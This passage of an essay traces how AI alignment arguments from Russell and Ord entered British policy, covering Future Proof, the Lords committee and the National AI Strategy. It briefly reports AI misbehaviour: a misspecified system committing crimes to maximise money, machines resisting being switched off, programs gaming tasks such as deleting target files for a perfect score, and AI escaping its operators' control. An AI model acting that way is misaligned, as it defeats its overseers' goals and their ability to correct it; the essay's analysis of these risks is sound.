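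The misspecification argument depends only on the proxy claim, so Russell did not need to mention NATO. But he would have reason to worry about preference change even if today's feeds did not cause it, because his proposed remedy, a machine that learns what people want, could make its job easier by changing what they want. He raised this problem in the debate with Pinker, and said that nobody yet knows which changes to human preferences are reasonable.

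## Toby Ord's proposals to the British government, 2020–2021

*The Precipice* came out in Britain in March 2020, the month the country entered its first Covid-19 lockdown. It was a very good time for Ord to tell the government that it was neglecting unlikely disasters. Officials had written in the 2017 National Risk Register, the public list of emergencies that Britain plans for, that emerging infectious diseases could cause up to 100 deaths. Their pandemic strategy was based on influenza and included no plans for a lockdown.

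In October 2020 the House of Lords appointed a committee to examine how the government assesses and plans for risks. On 27 January 2021 Ord sent the committee written evidence titled *Three lines of defence*, in which he argued that Covid, a forthcoming review of defence and foreign policy, and civil service reforms together gave ministers an excellent opportunity to act. He attached a warning from two Cambridge researchers, Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, that the government would repeat its mistake if it prepared only for more pandemics.

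Covid supported only part of Ord's case. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the House of Lords committee's final report, says that the government had ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority risks for a decade. Yet officials prepared for the wrong kind of pandemic. This is good evidence that British risk planning was weak, and it suggests that adding AI to an official list would not have achieved much by itself. It is not evidence that AI is dangerous, a claim for which Ord relied on the estimates in his book.

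### One in ten and one in six

Ord gave the committee his table of the chances of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He called the figures rough personal estimates and noted that "other experts will differ".

| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
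| Nuclear war, climate change and other damage to the environment | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Pandemics of natural origin | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars together | 1 in 10,000 |
| **All existential risks** | **1 in 6** |

The total roughly follows from the separate rows if the risks are independent of one another. The chance of getting through the century is then the product of the chances of escaping each catastrophe:

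0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.997 × 0.9998 ≈ 0.82

The 0.997 combines the three risks of 1 in 1,000, and the 0.9998 combines the two of 1 in 10,000. The full calculation gives a chance of catastrophe of about 18 percent, or 1 in 5.6. Without AI, it gives about 9 percent. AI therefore accounts for roughly half of Ord's total, which the figure of one in six alone does not show.

No data could confirm these numbers, and Ord's warnings about them became weaker when he revised the proposal as a working paper for Oxford's FHI. In January he had written that he estimated the total at one in six. *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk* (Ord, 2021) says that he calculated it, and omits the note about other experts. The table's caption still calls the figures rough, but a civil servant in a hurry could easily have mistaken them for a model's output.

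### Three lines of defence

Ord took his remedy from the private sector, where many firms, including banks, divide risk management among three groups. The people who run an activity manage its risks day to day, a central risk office holds them to account, and an independent auditor examines the whole arrangement.

Under the proposals, an AI Risk Unit in the business department would have promoted safety research, tracked progress in AI and brought technical experts into government. A new central office would have included an official to coordinate with that unit. Its head, a Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks, would have been answerable for whether departments managed their risks properly. Outside government, an AI specialist at a National Extreme Risks Institute would have reviewed all this work and recommended changes.

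Ord's detailed budget for the plan included office space. The AI Risk Unit would have three civil servants and cost about £260,000 a year. It was one of eight proposed units, with others covering areas such as biosecurity and the electrical grid. Together, the units, the central office and the institute would cost £4.12 million a year. The first changes would cost another £4.14 million a year, for an annual total of £8.26 million.

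The AI unit's budget looks tiny given Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI. A unit for extreme climate change, which he considered a hundred times less likely to cause such a catastrophe, would have cost almost exactly the same, and the biosecurity unit nearly twice as much. However, more than half of the money for initial changes, £2.19 million, was for AI. Most of this would have paid for technical experts across government, and the rest for a team of six to monitor the field.

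Ord justified the spending by its expected value, the benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. Covid had cost Britain over £300 billion in 2020 alone, according to an estimate Ord and Mercer later used. On that figure, the plan would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a similar loss by 1 in 36,000. This is a good reason to try something cheap, but nobody could measure so small a reduction, so the same reasoning would support a useless plan just as well. The case for Ord's plan therefore depended on whether the three lines would change what officials did.

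Sir Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, gave the committee a reason to doubt Ord's plan. He said that no minister or ministry would ever solve the problem, because none would have the rank to make the Chancellor and the Prime Minister spend more on something that was not happening. Ord had partly anticipated this objection by proposing that the deputy adviser report to an independent chair as well as to the head of the civil service, and that the institute be able to raise its own funds.

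He also told the peers that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million, and that some 20 experts had expressed interest in leading or working in the new bodies. These offers made the plan easier to start, but a sceptical minister could still have asked how independent the institute would be if its donors and staff already agreed that extreme risks deserved more money.

### The explanation in the annex

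In an annex to Ord's evidence, experts at FHI and Cambridge's CSER make the misspecification argument as part of their recommendations on research funding. They observe that developers train most AI systems to optimise a well-defined objective. This works for simple goals, such as winning at Go, but for many real tasks the goal is "too complex to be specified directly". A very capable system that pursued a wrongly specified goal could then take harmful actions. For example, a system with the goal of maximising the money in a bank account could commit crimes to do it.

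This is Russell's criticism of the standard model, though not labelled as such, and Ord had put it before a parliamentary committee. The experts listed "interruptibility", the study of machines that let people stop them, among the topics that deserved funding. However, they did not explain why a machine might resist being stopped, and therefore why people could not simply correct the system once it misbehaved. They also did not say how much the research would cost.

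The House of Lords lists Ord among the witnesses who sent only written evidence, and his was one of 99 written submissions. The two FHI researchers who gave oral evidence, Piers Millett and Cassidy Nelson, were biosecurity specialists.

The committee held its session on technology two weeks before Ord's submission. According to the transcript, the House of Lords' *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2021), Stephen Cave of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence objected to treating AI as one risk on a chart alongside flooding. He compared AI to steam power, saying that a committee on steam engines two hundred years ago might have worried about explosions and missed the industrialisation of warfare and rapid urbanisation. He suggested starting from bad outcomes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and asking how AI would make each one more likely.

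Cave's method would identify many effects that a table like Ord's leaves out. But it would identify misalignment only if someone using it already knew how a machine's objective could go wrong, because the outcomes Cave listed could all have more familiar causes. So in practice, the method needs the kind of explanation Ord put in his annex.

### *Future Proof* and the people behind it

Ord's proposals reached a wider audience on 2 June 2021, when the think tank CLTR published *Future Proof*. His fellow lead authors were Angus Mercer, CLTR's chief executive, and Sophie Dannreuther, its director. Mercer had been a policy adviser in the office of the international development secretary, and Dannreuther had been a strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office.

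CLTR also had close ties to the researchers whose ideas it promoted. Mercer and Dannreuther were affiliates of CSER, and CLTR's board included Nelson from FHI and Jade Leung, then a policy adviser at OpenAI. The three contributors to the chapter on AI were Leung, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (then part of FHI), and Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI ethics and policy at CSER.

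Ord and Mercer rated the government's attention to each risk by colour. They gave AI amber, for "some (but limited) policy focus", and biosecurity the worse rating of amber/red, although Ord had judged AI three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe. The AI rating covered all AI policy, and the contributors credited the government for its work on ethics, fairness and transparency. But they added that very few resources went into "the full spectrum of risks that AI safety researchers are concerned about", which would put the danger Ord had in mind closer to red.

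The chapter's five recommendations include spending £600,000 a year on monitoring progress in AI and £1.5 million a year on a scheme to bring technical experts into Parliament and the civil service, modelled on the American programme TechCongress. The contributors also asked for £200,000 a year to stress-test computer and AI systems throughout their working lives, with testers who would try to break into them.

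The two remaining recommendations, which had no price, were that Britain should keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons and persuade other countries to do the same, and that the Ministry of Defence should change its definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The ministry counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which the contributors considered almost human-level intelligence. No weapon then in development would have met that standard, so British diplomats could discuss autonomous weapons while leaving out all the systems being built.

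Most of the proposed funding for AI is in a separate chapter on research, written by Haydn Belfield of CSER. He proposed spending about £35 million a year on a pool of computing power that researchers could use for free. The pool would support work on AI safety, security and alignment, but also medical research, decarbonisation and open-source alternatives to commercial models. Belfield did not say how to divide it among these uses. He also recommended more funding for technical safety research but gave no figure. The computing pool makes up nearly two-thirds of the annual costs listed in the whole report, which total about £53 million.

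### What happened to the argument between January and June

The AI chapter sorts risks into three kinds. *Misuse risks* come from people who use AI unethically, for example to make fake videos for political disruption. *Accident risks* come from systems that behave in unintended ways. *Structural risks* come from AI's effects on society, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few companies.

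Misspecification would presumably count as an accident risk, but the chapter's example of an accident is a self-driving car that crashes because it fails to understand its surroundings. Such a car becomes safer as it becomes more capable, whereas a system with the wrong objective, the danger Russell and Ord had described, can do more harm. An official who learned about AI accidents from this chapter would reasonably expect better technology to solve the problem.

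The chapter covers misalignment in half a sentence, after the three kinds of risk. The contributors write that human-level AI would probably have great benefits, but that if it is "not aligned with human objectives and values" it is also an extreme risk. The executive summary has a similar line. Neither passage gives the misspecification argument, which explains why a machine that people built would have objectives other than theirs.

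The paragraph on alignment in Belfield's research chapter is a shortened version of the one in Ord's annex. It keeps the warning that a very capable system could do harm by pursuing "an incorrectly specified goal", but omits the bank account example and the explanation of why specifying the goal correctly is so hard.

| | Ord, January 2021 | Ord and Mercer, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Total existential risk this century | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
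| Risk from unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Not given |
| Why objectives go wrong | Many goals are too complex to specify directly | Not explained |
| Example of a misspecified goal | Maximising the money in a bank account | None |
| Safety research that the computing pool would support | Interpretability, interruptibility and other topics | Transparency, privacy, accountability, robustness and fairness |
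| Cost of the computing pool | Not estimated | About £35 million a year |
| Proposed head of risk management | Deputy National Security Adviser | Chief Risk Officer |

By June, topics such as privacy and fairness had replaced interruptibility on the list of safety research. Interruptibility is the subject of the off-switch game, and it matters mainly to people who worry that a machine may resist correction. The new topics were worthwhile and would have been familiar to anyone in AI policy, but a government could have funded the whole list without paying for any research on whether people will be able to switch off a capable system.

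*Future Proof* also omits Ord's estimate of the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. It gives his figure of one in six for all existential risks, on a page about extreme risks in general. It cites his working paper, which contains his full table of estimates, in a footnote and a reading list.

### The date of 2040

In the AI chapter, the contributors write that hundreds of scientists had answered a survey about when AI would reach general human-level intelligence, and that "the median response was 2040". They cite no source, although the report has footnotes for many less important claims.

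The most likely origin is a survey of AI experts by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The typical respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The science writer Tom Chivers (2021), discussing *Future Proof* in the online magazine UnHerd the following week, gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, and attributed the figures to surveys from 2014 and 2016. His 2050 date would fit the later end of Müller and Bostrom's range.

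If this is the source, the chapter left out an important detail. The typical respondent thought human-level AI was about as likely as not by 2040, rather than predicting it for that year. Chivers also pointed out that only about a third of the people approached had replied, and that those who did might not represent AI researchers in general. The executive summary of *Future Proof* is more careful than the chapter, mentioning "widespread debate and uncertainty" and giving no date.

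### Why they may have written it this way

Ord and Mercer wrote that they had focused on areas that policymakers neglected and on actions the government could take within twelve months, in time for a spending review. In a Future of Humanity Institute press release, Mercer pointed out that the government had already promised strategies on AI and national resilience and a review of biosecurity. He said ministers must put extreme risks "at the very heart" of these policies.

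Hardly anybody in government was working on alignment, so the aim of covering neglected areas should have given it more space. But the twelve-month limit favoured measures such as hiring experts or changing a definition. In a year, a department could do little for alignment except fund research, which would explain why the subject ended up in the research chapter.

The contributors also seem to have disagreed with Ord about emphasis. They were most struck that the wide use of existing AI systems could already lead to extreme risks. Whittlestone had already worked with Avin, Sundaram and colleagues on CSER's own evidence to the Lords, in which they called it "dangerously simplistic" to focus on individual hazards, because the danger of a technology depends on the society around it. They recommended asking, for instance, whether competition makes people more likely to deploy unsafe systems.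 Someone who thinks this way will naturally write about misuse and social structure before reward functions.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because Ord was just as brief in a later document that he signed himself. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a short briefing by Ord, Mercer and the centre's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has one clause on the subject: human-level AI could have catastrophic consequences "if it is not adequately aligned". It gives far more space to how many lines of defence a government needs. Ord was evidently content not to explain the AI risk when writing for officials.

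Ord may have had good tactical reasons. Chivers thought that even after Covid many people would find AI catastrophe too much like science fiction, and a minister who felt that way could still agree to hire experts and monitor the technology. These measures would help against almost any danger from AI. But officials who do not know how an AI system's objectives can go wrong cannot easily judge which experts to hire or what a stress test should look for. If a test measures only how well a system pursues its stated objective, a system that is very good at pursuing the wrong objective will score highest.

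### What the press made of it

FHI's press release simplified the message further. It listed "misuse of AI systems" among the main threats and put accidents and unexpected behaviour under the same heading. It recommended more funding for technical safety research "to help avoid the dangers of unsafe AI systems", but did not explain what made them unsafe. Ord compared a one in six chance of existential catastrophe to Russian roulette, and this was the figure journalists were most likely to remember.

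Three days after publication, the American news site Axios used both the figure and the comparison in *The world needs a chief risk officer*. The reporter wrote that the report should be required reading for leaders around the world. The article mentions superintelligence as an existential risk "by itself", then moves on to ransomware, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. It describes the proposals for government well, but its warning about AI is general and does not explain why a superintelligent machine would be a threat.

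Chivers did explain it at length, but he had to find his material elsewhere, in a 2018 collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, in which researchers let programs compete at a task and copy the winners with small random changes. In one simulation, researchers wanted creatures that would travel quickly between two points and hoped they would evolve clever limbs. The creatures evolved into tall towers that fell over in the right direction. In another, programs had to produce text files as similar as possible to a set of target files. One program deleted the targets, so that a blank file earned a perfect score.

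Chivers concluded that an AI pursues exactly the goal people give it, which may not be the goal they meant. He then added a step missing from Ord's annex, that a very powerful system might resist being switched off. He therefore stated the misspecification argument more completely than the report he was recommending. But the argument came from his own reading, and he had already written a book that dealt partly with existential risk, so his article is weak evidence that anyone learned the argument from *Future Proof*.

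He was less exact about the numbers. He wrote that the proposals would cost under £50 million a year, slightly less than the sum of the listed costs, although some of these may overlap. He also reported that AI researchers saw about a one in six chance of an "existential catastrophe" once human-level AI arrived, far above the 5 percent median in the survey Ord had used. He explained the term as "everybody dead", but Ord defines it more broadly.

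### The committee's answer

In its December 2021 report, the Lords committee recommended a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer. It also proposed extending the two-year period covered by the government's main risk assessment. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) noted in a news item that the Chief Risk Officer post and the longer assessment period had both featured in recent reports by CSER and FHI.

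The resemblance does not show that Ord persuaded the committee. In his evidence, he asked for a Deputy National Security Adviser, and he changed the title to Chief Risk Officer only in his later working paper. The title is common in private companies, so the peers could have found it without him. In the passage leading up to the recommendation, the committee credits several other witnesses, including Letwin and the statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter, with asking for an independent body, and does not cite Ord.

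The committee also departed from Ord's design by assigning audits, independent analysis and the setting of standards to a single office outside any department. Ord wanted the office that holds departments to account to be separate from the institute that audits the system, a distinction the later briefing called fundamental. The committee's office resembles Ord's auditing institute, but its head has the title he had intended for a different post.

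The peers were also sympathetic from the start. Three of the twelve members declared links with CSER: Lord Rees, who co-founded it, and Lord Browne and Lord Triesman, who were visiting researchers. Rees and Browne supplied quotations praising *Future Proof*, as did Letwin and Lord Harris, who both gave the committee oral evidence. Given these connections, the idea of a chief risk officer could have reached the committee by several routes, and Ord may have been involved in more than one of them.

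The peers accepted much of Ord's case for managing extreme risks better, but they took up much less of his case on AI, which made up half of his estimate of total risk. The summary of the committee's report covers pandemics, ageing infrastructure, supply chains and the malicious use of technology, and does not mention AI.

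## What the British government took up, 2021–2022

On 22 September 2021, ten weeks before the Lords committee reported, ministers published the *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Near the end, they wrote that the government takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. On the same day, Prime Minister Boris Johnson quoted Toby Ord to the UN General Assembly.

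Johnson's speech is poor evidence that the government had accepted Ord's and Russell's ideas, because he was talking about the climate. The strategy is better evidence, but it includes only the conclusion of the argument, without the reasoning.

### Johnson's sixteen-year-old

*PM speech at the UN General Assembly* (Johnson, 2021) opens by comparing humanity to a teenager. The average mammal species lasts about a million years, and humanity has been around for 200,000. If the million years were an 80-year human life, humanity would now be 16 or, in Ord's words, "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". Johnson seems to have taken the comparison from Ord as well as the quotation, since Ord makes it in *The Precipice*.

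He spent the rest of the speech on the climate conference that Britain was about to host in Glasgow, although Ord considered climate change a far smaller existential risk than AI. He mentioned AI once, as something start-ups were using to improve food production, and did not give even a general warning about it. The speech does show that somebody in Downing Street had read Ord, or read about him, and thought him worth quoting.

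Johnson had given the same assembly a general warning about AI in September 2019, shortly before *Human Compatible* came out and before Ord's book was available. He wondered then whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". He gave no such warning when he later quoted from Ord's book.

### The passages on AGI

The strategy's sentence on AGI opens a short section on risk, safety and long-term development. It adds only that non-aligned AGI would mean "unforeseeable changes" for Britain and the world. The section then covers dangers that need attention "here and now", such as deepfakes, foreign misinformation and attacks on infrastructure. The word "non-aligned" implies that the danger lies in the AI's aims, so the sentence does make the alignment claim, but barely. The surrounding text doesn't explain the word, or how a machine that people built could end up with the wrong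 aims.

An earlier passage, "The longer term", conceded that promised breakthroughs in AI had stayed about 20 years away since the 1950s and that AGI may sound like science fiction. But it said that concern about systems not aligned with humans was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". The government would focus first on the systems that exist today, but it took the "firm stance" that it must watch the technology, take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer development in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction".

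This passage has three footnotes in the UK government's web version. The two on alignment cite Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which Russell wrote with Allan Dafoe. Dafoe later headed the Oxford centre where Markus Anderljung, a contributor to *Future Proof*, worked. The third footnote cites a paper on AI ethics by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

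The strategy's drafters cited Russell to show that respectable people worry about alignment, but readers had to follow a footnote to find out why. The 2016 article by Dafoe and Russell, by contrast, treated the explanation of the problem as more important than the number of experts who agreed with it. The article, published in MIT Technology Review, was a reply to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had surveyed his colleagues and argued that the results refuted Bostrom's surveys of expert opinion. Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had not addressed the real reason for the impact of *Superintelligence*, which was its clear explanation of the problem.

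The end of the passage also suggests that the drafters had not absorbed Russell's book. They wrote that AI could disrupt the world as cars and the internet had, "long before any system 'wakes up'". Russell had said since 2014 that waking up was not the problem, so a civil servant who expected the danger to begin then would be watching for the wrong thing.

### What the government promised to do

The strategy's actions on long-term risk were mostly commitments to gather information. Within six months, the government would set up "horizon scanning functions" to improve its awareness of AI safety. The Office for AI, the unit responsible for AI policy, would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term safety and risks, including evaluating the government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure. The government would also monitor AI progress more precisely and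 quickly. Over a year or more, officials would work with defence, the security services and leading researchers to understand how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

This was a sensible order of work for a government that knew little about the subject, because a department that can't tell how fast AI is improving isn't ready to regulate it. But the National AI Strategy listed more than £2.3 billion of government investment in AI since 2014 and set no budget for assessing long-term risk. The most concrete power it mentioned was the National Security and Investment Act, which the government planned to use against "a small number of potentially concerning actors". The Act can stop a hostile buyer from acquiring a British AI company, but it is little use when a well-meaning British company has given its system the wrong objective.

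The promises on research were vaguer. A new national AI research programme would develop "trustworthiness, acceptability, adoptability, and transparency", and its emphasis on AI theory would "support safety". Alignment research could fit under either heading, but the whole budget could also be spent on other work.

Even so, the British government put the alignment claim into an official strategy fourteen months before ChatGPT was released. The two ministers who sponsored the strategy also promised "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world". They had no obvious political need to mention AGI, which makes it more interesting to know who persuaded them.

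### Who was behind the sentence?

Russell's link to the strategy is the best documented because the drafters cited him. But the citations support the earlier passage, and the section containing the sentence on AGI has no footnotes. The drafters could also have written first and looked for a respectable source afterwards. Without *Human Compatible*, they could still have cited the 2016 article, though Russell co-wrote it.

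The case that Ord and CLTR, the think tank behind *Future Proof*, influenced the government depends on the actions promised alongside the sentence on AGI. In June 2021, Ord and Mercer published recommendations that the government track AI progress, recruit more technical experts and provide computing power for research. Sixteen weeks later, in the paragraph after that sentence, the government promised to monitor progress, evaluate technical expertise and assess the value of research infrastructure. Three matches in one short paragraph are harder to attribute to chance than one would be, though any department writing an AI strategy would probably have considered experts and computers anyway.

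The strategy's wording does not indicate a particular source. It refers to "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", while Ord's table of risks lists "unaligned AI", *Future Proof* describes human-level AI that is "not aligned", and Russell prefers "general-purpose AI". The strategy also mentions "extreme risks that could be made real with AGI". "Extreme risk" is *Future Proof*'s term, but Whittlestone and Hobson's *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee* had also defined it for the peers. By the autumn of 2021, officials could have taken the term from several sources.

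There is better evidence that at least one minister knew about the Oxford researchers. In July 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the public for ideas on a national resilience strategy. Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, wrote in the document that the government needed to "follow and understand the work" of the "Oxford Institute on the Future of Humanity". She had the name slightly wrong, but she must have meant Ord's institute. She listed AI first among the threats to humanity. Her remark came shortly before the AI strategy was published, but it was a general warning and she was in a different department from the Office for AI, so it doesn't show that the people who drafted the strategy's sentence knew of the institute's work.

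In the briefing they wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in February 2022, Ord and Mercer welcomed the sentence as the first time the government had affirmed such a thing, but they did not say they had helped to bring it about. Their silence is little evidence either way, because the briefing was meant to persuade officials to do more, and advisers who publicly claim credit for what ministers write may not be invited back.

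Other people also had opportunities to influence the strategy. The AI Council, a group of outside experts, had called for a national AI strategy as the main request in its January 2021 roadmap. Ministers credited the council with a "central role" in gathering evidence for the strategy. Neither Ord nor CLTR received such credit in the strategy's description of how it was prepared. But the council's credit is for the strategy as a whole, which is mostly about skills, data and investment, so it does not show that the council wanted a sentence on AGI.

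DeepMind, the London AI company, had a reason to influence the strategy because its stated aim was to build AGI. It also had access to officials, since its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had advised the Office for AI since 2018. The strategy praised the company at length for predicting how proteins fold. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had written about AGI safety on his blog in 2019. He left Downing Street ten months before the strategy appeared, but he could have passed on his interest to officials who stayed. This evidence shows only that both men had an opportunity to influence the strategy.

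The sentence may also have come from Cambridge researchers, some of whom had written parts of CLTR's *Future Proof*. If Jess Whittlestone, for example, had suggested it to an official, Cambridge and CLTR could both reasonably have taken the credit. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether these researchers as a group influenced the strategy than which of their institutions did.

The group probably influenced the passage. The drafters relied on Russell as their authority, and the actions they promised look like a cautious version of the group's proposals. How much the group changed is less certain, since the government might have mentioned AGI anyway with DeepMind based in Britain. A dated draft, or an account from one of the officials who wrote the passage, would be better evidence than any comparison of texts.

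### The reply to the Lords

The Cabinet Office replied to the Lords committee on 17 March 2022. Its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) accepted 9 of the 30 recommendations, agreed "with the principle" of 18, rejected 2 and deferred the last until another review had finished. One rejected recommendation was to legally require operators of critical infrastructure to publish audited emergency plans. The other was to pay volunteers who miss work to help in a crisis.

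The government could agree with a proposal in principle while committing to very little. The committee's central proposal was the independent office under a Chief Risk Officer. Officials agreed with the principle of stronger accountability, said they were already working on it "within existing structures", and promised to consider the office and the post after two further inquiries. They said they worried that a chief risk officer might weaken the accountability of the people who manage each risk. Ord had designed his three lines of defence to avoid this by leaving each risk with its department. Officials may have feared that departments would come to rely on whoever checked their work.

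The government also said it had identified many of the improvements separately, through its own reviews and reports such as the National Audit Office's on Covid. This deserves some suspicion, because governments often claim to have already thought of an idea. But the idea of a chief risk officer had spread well beyond Oxford and CLTR. A month later, the Government Actuary's Department (2022), in *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer*, wrote of "several calls recently" for the post.

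The change that mattered most for AI was a technical one. The National Security Risk Assessment, the confidential document behind the public risk register, normally looked only two years ahead. The House of Lords committee found that the government's process had a "bias against low likelihood-high impact risks" and failed to account for long-term ones. A short horizon makes such risks look even smaller. Suppose that Ord's 1 in 10 chance of an AI catastrophe within a century were spread evenly over the hundred years. The yearly chance q would then satisfy

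(1 − q)¹⁰⁰ = 0.9, so q ≈ 0.00105

and the chance of catastrophe would depend on how far ahead officials look:

| Horizon | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 in 475 |
| 5 years | 1 in 190 |
| 15 years | 1 in 64 |
| 100 years | 1 in 10 |

The even spread is unrealistic, because people who feared an AI catastrophe in 2021 mostly expected it later, when the systems were more capable. That would make the two-year figure even smaller. Someone who fully accepted Ord's estimate could therefore have left AI out of a two-year assessment without making a mistake.

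The peers asked the government to assess risks over five years, with a separate fifteen-year assessment for long-term and low-likelihood risks. Officials agreed to look up to five years ahead "where appropriate", but did not adopt the fifteen-year assessment. They kept to two years for most malicious threats, which they considered too uncertain to assess further ahead, and promised a separate method for chronic risks, which build up slowly. They had been reviewing the whole method before the committee reported, with help from the Royal Academy of Engineering and several hundred other people and organisations, so it is hard to say how much the peers influenced the changes.

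### Why AI dropped out

Officials did not mention AI in their reply to the committee, and the peers had given them little reason to. The committee had heard evidence on AI as one of its case studies, but it decided that Britain should build "generalised resilience", the ability to cope with whatever happens, instead of trying to forecast individual disasters. For example, if several disasters could each cut off the electricity, the government should prepare for losing electricity.

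That is good advice for floods, cyberattacks and solar storms, but it works badly for the danger Ord and Russell described. Resilience is largely the ability to recover, and Ord and Mercer had pointed out in *Future Proof* that an existential catastrophe allows no meaningful recovery. Preventing one requires action while developers are still choosing a system's objectives, which stocks of food and generators do not help with. Resilience could still help with smaller AI accidents, which are much more likely. But misalignment did not fit easily into the approach to risk that the peers had adopted.

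At least one member had hoped the committee would instead grapple with extreme and existential risks, particularly from new technologies such as AI. He said in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), held that January, that he had joined expecting this. He credited his interest to *On the Future* (2018), by his fellow committee member Lord Rees, and not to Ord or Russell. His concern about existential risk from AI therefore came from a British book published before any of the three from 2019 and 2020.

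### What became of *Future Proof*'s recommendations

The table compares the recommendations most directly about AI, or about who manages extreme risks, with what the government did next. The government published the Integrated Review, a wide review of defence, security and foreign policy, in March 2021, three months before *Future Proof*. A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan or system to find its weaknesses.

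| Recommendation, June 2021 | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI | The AI strategy promised closer monitoring and horizon scanning | Adopted as a promise, without a budget |
| Bring AI experts into Parliament and the civil service | The AI strategy promised to evaluate the government's technical expertise | Partly adopted |
| Provide a pool of computing power for research | The AI strategy promised a review of the country's computing needs | Partly adopted |
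| Fund more research on AI safety | The AI strategy promised that a new research programme would "support safety" | Partly adopted |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command and control | The Ministry of Defence promised in 2022 to keep nuclear weapons under human political control | Partly adopted |
| Stress-test AI systems throughout their working lives | The nearest of the AI strategy's key actions was a plan to encourage independent checks on AI | Not adopted |
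| Change the definition of lethal autonomous weapons | The ministry still had no working definition at the end of 2023 | Not adopted |
| Appoint a Chief Risk Officer | The government put off a decision, then appointed a head of resilience | Partly adopted |
| Found an independent National Extreme Risks Institute | Officials preferred to work within existing structures | Not adopted |
| Improve the National Security Risk Assessment | The government extended its horizon to as much as five years | Already under way |
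| Use red teams across government | The Integrated Review had already made this a priority | Already under way |

The government did not adopt any of the eleven recommendations in full. It was already working on two of them, and somebody who looked only at the position in 2023 might have mistaken them for CLTR successes. Ord and Mercer acknowledged in *Future Proof* that the review of the risk assessment was in progress, and they praised the Integrated Review for its own red-team exercise. They also welcomed its promise to prepare for "low-probability, catastrophic-impact" events, but found it "surprisingly light on AI".

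In its Defence AI Strategy of June 2022, the Ministry of Defence promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. *Future Proof* had gone further and called for AI to be kept out of the whole chain of nuclear command, control and communications, arguing that it would make an accidental launch more likely. The ministry's promise would allow a machine to interpret radar signals and advise that an attack had begun, provided a person gave the order to respond. That person would have minutes to decide and would be relying on the machine's report.

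The post of head of resilience came with a reorganisation. The government published its Resilience Framework in December 2022. In the Lords debate a month later, a minister said the Cabinet Office now had a resilience directorate and a separate unit for COBRA, the government's emergency committee. This dealt with part of Ord's complaint, since the officials who planned ahead would no longer be the ones who responded to each emergency. But both teams belonged to the Cabinet Office, so neither was the outside auditor that he and the peers had asked for. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience called the framework "a promising step" but wrote that more was needed to achieve a "fundamental step change", a phrase Mordaunt had used in 2021.

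### AI in the National Risk Register

The government's new National Risk Register, published in August 2023, listed AI among the chronic risks, next to climate change and antibiotic resistance. This was not the form of AI risk Ord had in mind. The register's examples of possible harm were an increase in misinformation and, if the country handled AI badly, a less competitive economy, both of which fall short of even the general warning. Ministers had written in 2021 that they took non-aligned AGI seriously, but the 2023 register did not mention it.

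The classification also affected planning. For an acute risk, such as a pandemic or a power cut, officials describe a scenario and estimate its likelihood and potential damage, and departments plan for it. Chronic risks in the register had no such estimates. That suits a slow change such as the spread of misinformation, but an AI system escaping its operators' control would be a sudden event, for which departments would need a scenario and a plan.

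The same month, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) published a briefing paper on AI risk for CLTR and a security centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Whittlestone, who had helped write *Future Proof*'s chapter on AI, was one of the authors. They credited the government with growing ambition, but judged that Britain was still "inadequately resilient to the risks posed by AI".

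## The Reith Lectures of 2021

In December 2021 BBC radio broadcast four Reith Lectures in which Stuart Russell argued that researchers were building AI the wrong way. The series, named after the BBC's first director-general, John Reith, has run almost every year since 1948. Past lecturers include Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and Stephen Hawking. Russell was the first computer scientist to give the lectures, according to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), an announcement from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which he founded at Berkeley.

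In his 1984 Reith Lectures, the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program could never be enough to give a computer a mind. Russell's argument does not depend on whether Searle was right, and Russell could make that point with authority as a co-author of one of the field's main textbooks. The lectures also gave him far more room to explain than newspapers had. In UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021), he said that AI was all over the media but "the opportunities for in-depth explanation are few".

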